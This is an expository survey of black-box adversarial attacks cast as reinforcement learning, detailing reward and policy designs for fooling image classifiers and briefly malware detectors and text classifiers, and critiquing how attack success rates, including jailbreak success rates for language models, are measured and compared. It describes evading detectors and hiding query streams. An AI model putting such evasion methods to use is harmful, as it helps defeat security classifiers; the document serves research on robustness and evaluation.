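# Black-box attacks framed as reinforcement learning, and whether their reported success rates can be reproduced and compared

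## What is a black-box attack, and what does its success rate count?

A black-box attack is a search for inputs that make a machine-learning model fail, carried out by someone who can see the model's outputs but not its inner workings. The standard example is an attack on an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural-network classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel it after a change too small for a person to notice. Many papers treat the search for such changes as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and report the result as an attack success rate (ASR). Readers rank attacks by this rate. Whether the ranking is meaningful depends on what each group of researchers counted and whether others get a similar count when they run the attack.

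In symbols, a classifier f takes an image x, whose colour values all lie between 0 and 1, and returns a score fₖ(x) for every class k. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Let y be the correct label, and suppose the classifier predicts it. A change δ, with one entry for every colour value, is an adversarial perturbation if

argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x + δ must itself be a valid image. So the label changes while the size of the change, ‖δ‖, stays within a distortion budget ε. Most papers measure size by one of two norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the l₂ norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, use the l∞ norm with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection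 of small colour pictures in ten classes. Image files usually store colour in steps from 0 to 255, so no value may move by more than about 8 steps.

The formula assumes that the altered picture still shows what the original showed, so y is still the right answer. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, states this assumption explicitly. It also distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one.

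### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to a small change in each of the image's colour values. The attacker can then use the gradients to change the image in the direction that increases the error. A black-box attacker has to get the same information, or do without it, by sending inputs to the target model (many papers say "victim model") and reading the outputs. One input and its output make one query.

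How much an attacker learns from a query depends on the type of access. With score-based access, the attacker receives the score of every class and can tell how close a failed attempt came. With decision-based access, the attacker receives only the final label, and most small changes to the image don't change it. Suya and colleagues describe how these attackers usually start from an image that already gets the wrong label and then move it closer to the original. Some commercial interfaces return scores for only the top few classes.

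A transfer attack avoids most of the querying. The attacker trains or borrows a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting images to the target model, hoping they fool it too. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes an early version in which the attacker had the target model label part of the original training data and trained the substitute on those labels. Hybrid attacks combine a substitute with further queries of the target.

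The number of queries usually matters because the owner of an online model may charge for each one, limit how quickly they can be sent, or notice a suspicious stream of near-identical pictures. An attacker who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware, however, can query it indefinitely. Most researchers still set a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries per image before the attack counts as failed, usually 10,000.

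A score-based attack can do well without learning anything. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink as the search goes on, and the search stops at the first wrong label. Later researchers, including Krone and colleagues, use the method as the baseline to beat because it is simple and strong.

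### Reinforcement learning in a small example

Random search keeps only the best image found so far, while a reinforcement-learning attack also keeps a rule for choosing what to try next and improves that rule as results come in.

Take a program that has to find its way out of a maze. The program is the agent and the maze is its environment. The state is the square on which the agent stands, an action is a step in one of four directions, and the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for any other step. One run from entrance to exit is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, usually a neural network or a probability distribution. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

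G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which discounting makes the shorter route better. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that collects its reward of 1 in 15 steps earns about 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps earns 0.84.

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the state never changes, the problem is called a bandit, and the agent can learn only which action gives the most reward.

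In an attack, the target model is part of the environment. An action alters the input, and the target model's output determines the reward. The agent learns from rewards alone, so it never needs the target model's gradients. This is the main reason to frame a black-box attack as reinforcement learning. Krone and colleagues add a second reason, which is that designers of reinforcement-learning algorithms have already put much work into learning from few trials, and in an attack every trial is a query.

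In the attacks this report covers, the attacker uses reinforcement learning, and the target can be an image classifier, a malware detector or a language model. Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents are a separate subject, despite the similar name. They target a trained policy, such as one that plays a video game, and the attacker may use any search method to disturb what the policy observes so that it acts badly.

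### The choices inside the fraction

The attack success rate is the fraction of test cases on which the attack counts as successful. Mahmood and Rathbun surveyed 20 black-box attacks to see when their results are comparable. Their denominator includes only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. For the numerator, they list three conditions: the label is wrong, the attack stayed within its query budget, and the altered image lies within distance ε of the original. Papers differ in which of these conditions they use, so each condition has a switch, set to 1 if a paper uses it and 0 if it does not.

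An attack's success rate depends on which images are counted. Krone and colleagues attack a classifier that labels 94.98% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and they test only on those 9,498 images. If an attack fools the classifier on 9,000 of them, its success rate is 94.8%. Dividing by all 10,000 images instead gives 90.0%, and also counting the 502 images that the classifier already had wrong as successes gives 95.0%. The gaps widen with weaker classifiers. One of the models that Krone and colleagues attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, labels about 77% of images correctly without interference, so an attack that changed nothing would score nearly 23% if the model's ordinary mistakes counted as successes. They avoid this by sampling only from correctly labelled images.

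The definition of success matters at least as much. It is far easier to make a classifier give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) than a chosen one (a targeted attack). Mahmood and Rathbun compile figures for P-RGF, an attack that estimates the target model's gradient with help from a substitute model. Against the same type of classifier and under the same distortion budget, the untargeted version needed 328 queries on average and the targeted version 5,498. The success rates were 100% and 98.05%, which barely reflect the difference in difficulty. A language model's response has no label to check, so a judge (a person, a rule or another model) has to decide whether it counts as a success.

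The success rate also depends on the query budget. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack and RIBA, the attack of Krone and colleagues, both reach 100% within 10,000 queries. The median number of queries is 67 for Square Attack and 50 for RIBA, so with a budget of 50 queries, RIBA would have scored about 50% and Square Attack less. When the budget is large enough for every decent attack to succeed, a success rate reported without it is almost uninformative.

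An attack may also be allowed several attempts at each image, which are easy to confuse with queries. For one experiment on handwritten digits, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times on each image from different random starts and counted the image as broken if any run succeeded. This is a legitimate way to measure a model's robustness, and they disclose it, but the result describes 50 runs together and is a poor guide to what one run would achieve. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while the usual calculation gives the share of attack *goals* achieved within however many attempts the rules allow.

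The distortion budget can greatly change the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran Bandits, a gradient-estimating attack, on a digit classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. Under this attack, the classifier labelled 80.1% of the images correctly with an l₂ budget of 2.0, but only 12.5% with a budget of 3.0.

Mahmood and Rathbun use two attacks on the same classifier to show why success rates measured under different conditions can't be compared directly. They report 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, but Square Attack had to keep its distortion within an l₂ distance of 5, while ZO-ADMM had no limit. Their point is sound, but the example contains errors. Their own table gives ZO-ADMM 98%. They mark Square Attack as having no query budget, although Andriushchenko and colleagues set one of 10,000, and the 92.2% does not match the original paper's failure rate of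 7.1%, which implies 92.9% success. If specialists writing about this problem can lose track of the conditions, a casual reader of two abstracts is unlikely to compare the rates correctly.

### From a measured rate to a claim about attacks

They acknowledge that their formula also simplifies by treating an attack as deterministic. Square Attack chooses its squares at random and a reinforcement-learning agent explores at random, so a second run on the same images can give a different success rate. The rate can also change with a different sample of images. The rate in a results table is therefore one of many that the same experiment could have produced, and researchers usually want to draw conclusions that apply beyond that one result.

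Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain the difference between a measured rate and the quantity it estimates. In their example, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. These rates describe the patients in the trial, but calling the treatment superior is a claim about patients who were never in it. Statisticians call the measured rate an estimate, and the quantity it is meant to approximate in the wider population the estimand. The same distinction applies to tests of jailbreaks, which are methods of altering a prompt so that a language model complies with a request it should refuse. If two jailbreaks had the same rates as the two treatments, calling one superior would still be a claim about more than the cases tested.

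Part of the gap is sampling error. With 20 patients in each group, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.25 runs from about −0.05 to 0.55, so the new treatment may have no effect. With 100 in each group, it runs from about 0.12 to 0.38. More test cases narrow this interval but don't remove the other causes of the gap.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that, if both hold, make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the estimands (the quantities being estimated) to be comparable. A clinical trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. For an attack, the estimand depends on the population of goals (which images or requests), the criterion for success, and the constraints on the attacker. A success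 rate within 500 queries and one within 10,000 are therefore different quantities, and no significance test can correct for the difference.

The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the procedure must measure what it claims to measure. The test cases must resemble the population they represent, and the method used to judge success must agree with the criterion the researchers intended.

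Even when both conditions hold, a higher success rate is not enough to make an attack superior. A treatment with better survival may have side effects or cost too much, and an attack that succeeds more often may take far longer to run. Suya and colleagues object that researchers compare transfer attacks at equal numbers of optimisation steps, although an attacker would care about elapsed time. Given equal time, some of the attacks complete more steps and reach higher success rates. Researchers also have to choose a criterion worth measuring. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which researchers could measure perfectly without learning anything about safety.

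Their paper is about language models, but the two conditions also apply to image classifiers, where one is easier to meet than the other. The correct label of a test image is known in advance, so a program can check success without interpretation, as long as the change is too small to alter the image's content. Most of the risk there comes from mismatched budgets and denominators. With language models, a judge has to classify each response as a success or a failure. If the judge errs more often on one model's responses than on another's, two equally vulnerable models will have different reported success rates.

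## How is an attack on an image classifier written as a reinforcement-learning problem?

To write an attack as a Markov decision process, researchers must choose a state, an action, a reward and when the episode ends. They must also decide whether the agent keeps what it has learned when it moves on to the next image. A per-input attack starts learning afresh on every image, while a trained-policy attack trains a policy on many images and then applies it to new ones. RIBA, the attack by Krone and colleagues, is a per-input attack with a very simple decision process. Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) instead trained a policy on thousands of images in *Adversarial Agents*, using a state that can change at every step.

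### RIBA: one image, one state, one step

In RIBA the state is the image x under attack, and it never changes. An action δ is a complete perturbation, with one number for each colour value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so δ has 3,072 entries. The entries can take any value, and the attack makes them fit the distortion budget ε with the function

p(x, δ) = clip(x + ε · tanh δ, 0, 1).

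Here tanh is an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. An entry of 0 leaves its colour value unchanged, an entry of 1 moves it by about 0.76ε, and no entry moves it by more than ε. The clip operation then limits each colour value to the valid range from 0 to 1. Every action therefore gives a valid image within the budget, so the agent doesn't have to learn the limit from penalties.

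The attacker submits p(x, δ) to the target model and reads the class probabilities. Write T(δ) for the probability of the true class and W(δ) for the highest probability of any wrong class. The reward is

R(δ) = log W(δ) − log T(δ).

The reward is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong, so the attacker can tell from the sign whether the attack has worked. A failed attempt still gives useful information, because a reward of −1 is closer to success than a reward of −7. The attacker needs score-based access to compute the reward. Krone and colleagues adapted the formula from ZOO, an earlier gradient-estimating attack. They dropped a parameter that controls the strength of the final perturbation, since RIBA stops at the first perturbation that works.

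An episode lasts one step because a second step would start from the same state as the first. The attack on one image repeats these episodes until the classifier gives a wrong label, up to a limit of 10,000. The attacker starts each image with a new agent.

### How the agent learns from stored queries

RIBA is a simplified version of soft actor-critic, a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. The actor is the policy. It has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the 3,072 entries and draws a perturbation as δ = μ + σξ, where ξ is standard normal noise. Normally a neural network would compute μ and σ from the state, but this problem has only one state, so RIBA stores the 6,144 numbers directly. The critic, Q(δ), predicts the reward of a perturbation using a neural network with one hidden layer of six units.

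A replay buffer holds every perturbation the attacker has tried on this image, along with its reward. The attack runs as follows:

1. Submit five random perturbations and store the results.
2. Draw a perturbation from the actor and submit it. If the label is wrong, stop; otherwise store the perturbation and its reward r.
3. Update the critic 40 times, each time reducing the average of (Q(δ) − r)² over pairs from the buffer.
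4. Update the actor 120 times, each time reducing the average of α log π(δ) − Q(δ) over fresh draws from the actor, where π(δ) is the probability density the actor assigns to δ.
5. Go back to step 2.

Only the first two steps require queries to the target model. In step 4, the attacker uses the critic in place of the target model. Because the attacker owns the critic, it can compute the critic's gradient and shift μ towards perturbations with a higher predicted reward. If the actor took only one small step per query, it would leave most of the information in the buffer unused.

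Krone and colleagues measured how many queries extra actor updates save in an ablation, an experiment that changes one design choice at a time, on 200 CIFAR-10 images with three seeds. The attack needed 120 queries on average with 20 actor updates per query, 107 with 120 updates, and 108 with 160. They attribute the limit to the actor training on outdated information. At the chosen setting, an average attack on one small image takes roughly 12,000 actor updates and 4,000 critic updates. That is a sensible trade when queries are limited and computation is plentiful, although going from 20 to 120 updates saves only about 11% of the queries.

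The term α log π(δ) keeps the actor exploring. Without it, the standard deviations could shrink until the actor proposed nearly the same perturbation every time. The algorithm adjusts α to hold the policy's entropy, a measure of its spread, near a target value. This target is usually the negative of the number of action dimensions, here −3,072. Krone and colleagues found by trial that using the negative of the number of colour channels, −3, reduced the average number of queries from 306 to 107. If all the standard deviations are equal, the formula for the entropy of a Gaussian gives σ ≈ 0.09 for the usual target and σ ≈ 0.24 for theirs. RIBA therefore searches nearly three times as widely around its current best guess as it would with the usual target.

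### A bandit problem, and close to gradient estimation

RIBA's unchanging state makes it a bandit problem, and the general formula for the value of an action shows what follows from that. In any decision process, the value of action a in state s is

reward(s, a) + γ · V(s′),

where s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the best return the agent can expect from there, and γ is the discount factor. (If chance affects the next state, V(s′) is an average.) In RIBA the next state is x whatever the agent does, so the second term is the same for every perturbation. The best action is simply the one with the highest immediate reward, and looking ahead can't help.

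The target model also always gives the same output for the same input, so the rewards contain no noise. This leaves an ordinary black-box optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for a high value of a function they can evaluate but not differentiate. Gradient-estimating attacks address the same problem, and a short derivation shows how similar the two approaches are.

Suppose the agent draws δ from a Gaussian with mean μ and the same standard deviation σ in every entry. It wants to move μ so as to raise the expected reward

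J(μ) = ∫ R(δ) π(δ) dδ.

Only π depends on μ, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. For a Gaussian, log π(δ) is a constant minus ‖δ − μ‖² / 2σ², so its gradient with respect to μ is (δ − μ)/σ², or ξ/σ. Therefore

∇J(μ) = E[ R(μ + σξ) · ξ ] / σ,

where E is the average over the noise ξ. That noise averages to zero, so subtracting the constant R(μ) from the reward leaves the result unchanged:

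∇J(μ) = E[ ((R(μ + σξ) − R(μ)) / σ) · ξ ].

The fraction is a finite difference that estimates the slope of the reward in the direction ξ from the change over a step of size σ. *AutoAttacker* (Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen) uses the same kind of fraction to describe gradient-estimating attacks. Averaging many random directions, each weighted by its slope, gives the gradient of R as σ shrinks towards zero. An agent that moves the mean of a Gaussian in this way therefore estimates the gradient by sampling. NES, which Krone and colleagues list among earlier gradient-estimating attacks, uses this estimator.

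RIBA gets its direction from the critic, as the average of ∇Q(μ + σξ). By Stein's lemma, this average equals E[ Q(μ + σξ) · ξ ] / σ, which is the sampling formula with Q in place of R. The entropy term doesn't affect μ, because a Gaussian's entropy doesn't depend on its centre. A perfect critic would therefore move μ in exactly the direction that the sampling estimator approximates. The attacks differ in how they use query results. A plain sampling estimator averages the latest few and discards them, while RIBA, whose name fairly describes it as "reinforcement learning inspired", fits a function to all the results so far.

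The bandit structure also lets the attacker draw many perturbations at once and send them as a batch, whereas in most decision processes the agent has to wait for the next state before choosing another action. In the experiments of Krone and colleagues, batches of eight cut the average number of calls to the target model from 107 to 24, and batches of 64 cut it to 13. The number of images sent rose, however, to 192 (24 × 8) and 832 (13 × 64). They call batching on a single image a unique property of RIBA. Based on the derivation, it does not seem unique, because the sampling estimator also averages over independent draws that an attacker can submit together.

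### What the logarithm is worth

In Krone and colleagues' ablation, the logarithm in the reward had the largest effect. It reduced the average number of queries from 579 to 107 and raised the success rate from 99% to 100% of the images.

Suppose the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.999 and the best wrong class 0.0005, and a perturbation changes these to 0.998 and 0.001. The difference between the two probabilities changes by only 0.0015, so the attempt looks like a failure with nothing to learn from. The difference between their logarithms changes by 0.69, because the wrong class's probability has doubled. Most classifiers compute probabilities from raw scores with the softmax function, which turns large differences between scores into tiny differences between probabilities near 0 and 1. Taking the difference of the logarithms recovers the exact gap between the raw scores.

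The logarithm matters more than the number of updates per query. Without it, RIBA would have needed more queries than Square Attack, which averaged 147 against the same classifier. The ablation may exaggerate this effect because it kept every other setting at the value that worked best with the logarithm. The benefit also depends on an interface that returns probabilities at full precision. If the target model rounded them to two decimal places, the change in the example would not appear in the output, with or without a logarithm.

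### A policy trained on thousands of images

Domico and colleagues define the state as the image xₜ after t steps, its true label, and the target model's output for xₜ. In each action, the agent picks five colour values and changes each by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker sends the resulting candidate image to the target model, so each step uses one query. The episode ends when the target model misclassifies the image or the agent runs out of steps.

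They built two versions with different aims. Max Loss lowers the target model's confidence in the true label as far as it can within an l₂ distortion budget. Write ℓ(x) for the logarithm of the true class's probability. If the total perturbation in the candidate image is longer than the budget, the attack first shrinks it to fit. Calling the result x′, the rule for the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = x′ if ℓ(x′) < ℓ(xₜ), and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ otherwise,

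and the reward is ℓ(xₜ) − ℓ(xₜ₊₁). The attack keeps a change only if it helps, and an unhelpful change earns zero. Adding up the rewards of an episode without discounting gives the total fall in ℓ from the first image to the last. Discounting, with γ = 0.99, gives the agent a reason to save queries.

The reward in Max Loss doesn't take the wrong classes into account, so it can rise without changing the predicted class. The true class can lose most of its probability and still rank first if the rest is spread over the other nine classes. RIBA's reward, by contrast, turns positive exactly when a wrong class overtakes the true one.

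The main experiments used a budget of 0.3, which is small for steps of this size. An action that changes five values by the full 0.05 has a length of about 0.11, and changing 36 values by 0.05 uses up the budget, so seven or eight full-sized actions would be enough to reach the limit. But the trained Max Loss agents needed between about 255 and 345 queries per successful attack on new images. Most of those queries must have been for proposals that the rule rejected, for smaller changes, or for redistributing a budget that was already used up.

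Min Norm, the other version, has no fixed budget and tries to keep the perturbation small through the reward. The attack keeps a candidate if

[ℓ(xₜ) − ℓ(x′)] + c · [‖xₜ − x₀‖ − ‖x′ − x₀‖] > 0,

where x₀ is the original image and ‖·‖ is the l₂ norm. The first bracket is the fall in confidence and the second is the reduction in distortion, with a weight c of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

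The paper gives two different rewards for Min Norm. Its definition multiplies the fall in confidence by c, while a later passage multiplies the distortion by c, as in the rule above. With c = 0.01, a step that lowers ℓ by 0.5 and lengthens the perturbation by 0.02 has a reward of 0.4998 under the later formula but −0.015 under the definition, even though the transition rule accepts the step. Domico and colleagues report that raising c lowers both success and distortion, which fits the later formula. The definition is therefore probably a mistake, but someone who rebuilt the attack from it alone would get a different agent.

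### What training added

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It runs the current policy for a while, then estimates the advantage A of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected in that state. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If w is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

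min( w · A, clip(w, 1 − 0.1, 1 + 0.1) · A ).

The clipping removes any incentive to raise or lower an action's probability by more than 10% in one round, which keeps a lucky batch from ruining the policy. PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one, so it makes less use of each query than RIBA, which can keep learning from old queries for as long as it is attacking the same image.

Domico and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 test set into 5,000 images for training and 5,000 for evaluation, and split the SVHN test set in half too. They trained agents against three classifier architectures for 1,200 policy updates, with three seeds each. During training, the success rate of Max Loss rose by an average of 8.7% against ViT-B/16, 9.3% against ResNet-50 and 13.2% against VGG-16. The success rate of Min Norm rose by 5.1%, 5.6% and 9.7%, respectively. The average number of queries per successful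 attack fell by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 16.9% on SVHN for Max Loss, but for Min Norm it fell only against VGG-16, by 6.6%.

They attribute the difference to how each version handles distortion. Max Loss enforces its budget in the transition rule, while the Min Norm agent has to learn to limit distortion from the reward. This also matters for RIBA, because Krone and colleagues suggest adapting it to the l₂ norm by adding a distortion penalty, which was the weaker approach here.

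The agents improved with training, but an untrained agent was already fairly successful. After training, Max Loss succeeded on 64% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 59% of the SVHN ones against VGG-16. The paper doesn't specify whether the 13.2% gain is in percentage points or relative to the starting rate, but the starting rate is roughly half of the images either way. An agent with random weights can get that far because the transition rule discards every unhelpful change, much as Square Attack does. Training then improves the changes that the agent proposes. The rates also seem to include a few images that the classifier got wrong before any attack. Domico and colleagues note that the success rate at a budget of zero would equal the classifier's error rate, which is between 2% and 5% for their models.

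The agents could apply what they learned to new images. For Max Loss, success rates on the evaluation images were within four percentage points of those on the training images in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. This supports the central claim for a trained policy, at least for new images from the same dataset and the same target model.

### Three designs in between

AutoAttacker (Tsingenopoulos et al., 2019) targets a classifier of handwritten digits. Its state combines features of the current image, the class the attacker wants, and the target model's output. Each action changes all 784 pixels at once, and the changes accumulate over an episode of at most 100 steps. The reward is the sum of the wanted class's score, its lead over the other classes if it has one, and a bonus for small changes. The agent has no separate training phase. It attacks the test images one after another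 and keeps its networks and replay buffer throughout, so it can use what it learned on earlier digits.

AutoAttacker's results were weak. It succeeded in 44% of targeted attacks and 73.4% of untargeted ones when allowed to change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that learning could stall if the agent tries similar actions, because the critic then receives similar rewards, its gradient becomes uninformative, and the actor produces more of the same. They updated each network once per query, whereas RIBA makes dozens of updates. In targeted attacks, they also added exploration noise directed towards a real image of the target class. They report no run with the noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the 44% came from the policy.

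*Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes DBAR, which uses only the classifier's labels. The reward for a perturbation δ is 1/‖δ‖ if it changes the label and −1/‖δ‖ if it doesn't, where ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any colour value. The reward is therefore higher for smaller perturbations when the attack succeeds and for larger ones when it fails. Until the first success, the reward depends only on the perturbation's size. Huang and colleagues suspect that difficulty finding a first success explains why DBAR's success rate was only 78% against one of their classifiers.

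The method's update rule multiplies each reward by the gradient of log π, although they describe the method as guided by rewards instead of gradients. The rule is the sampling formula derived above, with a baseline and PPO's clipping added. It works even though a label changes abruptly, because the share of random draws that land on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary changes gradually as μ moves. The expected reward therefore has a usable gradient even where the reward itself has none.

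DBAR has two versions. The context-free version attacks a single image and is a bandit, like RIBA. The context-aware version trains on many images, and the next state is a randomly drawn image. Once trained, it can produce perturbations without querying the target model. After 60 rounds of training, these perturbations succeeded about 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. With further training, the success rate fell slightly while the perturbations shrank, because the reward is higher for smaller ones. Huang and colleagues don't mention a separate set of test images for this experiment, so these success rates may not hold for new images.

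*Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023 workshop paper) describes RLAB, an attack that divides the image into small square patches. At each step, the attack measures how much adding noise to each patch, or removing noise already there, would change the true class's probability. The state consists mainly of patch rankings based on these measurements, along with the class probabilities and the recent distortion. The agent chooses only a number N between 1 and 8. The attack then adds noise to the N + 1 most sensitive patches and removes it from the N patches where it matters least. The reward is the shift in probability away from the true class, divided by the change in l₂ distance.

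The attack relies more on the ranking than on the learned policy, and computing the ranking also requires outputs from the target model. When Sarkar and colleagues replaced the learned choice of N with a tuned fixed rule, the average number of queries rose from 169 to 210 and the average l₂ distortion from 4.03 to 5.62, so the policy saves about a fifth of the queries. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) later let the agent choose the two numbers of patches separately and added other distortions, such as blur and changes in brightness. In both papers, the agent is trained on 80% of a dataset's validation images and tested on the rest. The two papers' reward formulas have opposite signs, and the 2023 formula, read literally, would reward the agent for making the classifier more confident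 in the right answer.

| Attack | State | Action | Reward | Access | Kept between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIBA (2026), Krone and colleagues | One unchanging image | Whole perturbation, squashed into an l∞ budget | Log probability of the best wrong class minus that of the true class | Scores | Nothing |
| DBAR, context-free (2022), Huang and colleagues | One unchanging image | Whole perturbation | 1/size after a success, −1/size after a failure | Label only | Nothing |
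| DBAR, context-aware (2022), Huang and colleagues | A randomly drawn image at each step | Whole perturbation | As in the context-free version | Label only | Trained policy |
| AutoAttacker (2019), Tsingenopoulos and colleagues | Image features, wanted class, model output | Change to all 784 pixels, added to earlier changes | Wanted class's score and lead, plus a bonus for small changes | Scores | Networks and replay buffer, which keep learning during the attack |
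| RLAB (2023 to 2025), Sarkar and colleagues | Patches ranked by sensitivity, class probabilities, recent l₂ distances | Number of patches to distort and to restore | Probability shifted away from the true class per unit of l₂ change | Scores | Trained policy |
| Max Loss (2025), Domico and colleagues | Current image, true label, model output | Change to five colour values | Fall in the true class's log probability | Scores | Trained policy |
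| Min Norm (2025), Domico and colleagues | Current image, true label, model output | Change to five colour values | The same fall, balanced against added distortion | Scores | Trained policy |

### Is a training phase part of the attack?

Domico and colleagues object that most attacks handle each image separately, without using anything learned from earlier ones. They imagine an intruder with limited query access who repeatedly tries to evade a face-recognition system. Such an attacker would improve with practice, and an evaluation that resets the attack after every image would miss the improvement. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had earlier made the same objection to gradient-estimating attacks.

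The 2025 paper also criticises earlier reinforcement-learning attacks for optimising each input independently, citing AutoAttacker and a version of RLAB, but neither fits that description. AutoAttacker keeps its replay buffer so that queries on one image can help with the next, and RLAB trains on most of a validation set before evaluation.

Krone and colleagues put RLAB in the trained-policy group and take the opposite view. They argue that a black-box attack usually aims to produce each perturbation independently and with as few queries as possible, and that a dedicated training phase departs from that aim. Their decision process would allow training across images, but they chose not to do it. They also point out that a real attacker may care about only a few selected images. A policy that improves over thousands of images is of little use to such an attacker.

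Much of the disagreement depends on how many images the attacker plans to attack. A 16.9% reduction saves about 60 queries per successful attack at the query counts Domico and colleagues report. It would therefore take nearly 1,700 successful attacks to offset every 100,000 queries used in training, ignoring the benefit of the higher success rate. They don't report how many queries training took, so nobody can calculate the break-even point from their paper.

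Domico and colleagues suggest two ways to make the training queries less of a problem. An attacker could spread them over a long period to make detection less likely, or train the agent on a substitute model before attacking the real target. Spreading out the queries wouldn't reduce a per-query charge. Training on a substitute would avoid both detection and the charge, but the experiments trained each agent on the same model it later attacked, so they don't show how well a policy would work on a different model. Domico and colleagues expect that adapting a trained policy to a new target would take less effort than starting over, but they leave testing this to future work.

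A trained policy also depends on the target staying the same. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explicitly assume that the owner doesn't retrain the model or add countermeasures between queries. A per-input attack needs this assumption to hold only while it attacks one image, which takes RIBA about a hundred queries on CIFAR-10. If the owner updates the model every week, a policy that took a month to train in secret may be out of date before the attacker uses it.

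Learning across images could plausibly help a persistent attacker with many targets, but the published gains are modest and the resources needed to achieve them are unknown. Whether an attack learns across images also changes what its success rate measures. RIBA's rate is for an attacker with no experience of the target model, while Max Loss's rate is for one who has already completed 1,200 rounds of training against it. The two percentages therefore estimate different quantities, even on the same images with the same budgets. In Krone and colleagues' terms, only RIBA's describes a typical black-box attack.

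## What changes when the target reads files, network traffic or text?

An attacker can change a colour value in an image by a hundredth and see how the classifier's scores respond. Program files, network packets and sentences don't allow such small steps because they consist of discrete bytes or words. The size of a change also stops being a sensible limit. Adding a large amount of unused material to a program may leave its behaviour unchanged, while altering one byte can stop it from running, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore replace the distortion budget with a validity condition, which takes far more effort to check than a norm takes to compute. A malicious file must still run as before, a packet must still work, and a language model's response must provide what the attacker asked for.

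### Small steps in probability

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) tried to make a text classifier perform a different task from the one it was trained for. They trained a small program to translate each new input into words the classifier knows. When they had the classifier's weights, they used a smooth approximation to the choice of words so that they could follow the gradient. When they could see only its labels, they treated the program as a policy, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

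This works for the same reason as DBAR, the label-only attack on images: probabilities can change gradually even where words and labels can't. Suppose the agent picks action i with probability pᵢ and receives reward Rᵢ. Its expected reward is J = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …, and if a softmax function computes the probabilities from adjustable scores θᵢ, then

∂J/∂θᵢ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − J).

Training raises the score of any action that pays better than average, and the formula involves no measure of distance between actions.

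### Malware detectors and the random agent

*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a formulation of malware evasion that later researchers built on. The target is a static detector, which judges a Windows program by inspecting the file without running it. The state is a list of 2,350 numbers summarising the file. Each action selects a type of change from a fixed menu, and software fills in most of the details at random. All the changes are intended to preserve the program's behaviour. The reward is 10 if the detector then labels the file benign and 0 otherwise, so the attacker needs only decision-based access. An episode ends at the first success or after ten changes.

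The researchers trained one agent on each of four malware collections and tested it on 200 files it had not seen. For comparison, they used a program that chose at random from the same set of changes.

| Collection | Trained agent | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| VirusShare (mixed malware) | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a malware family) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

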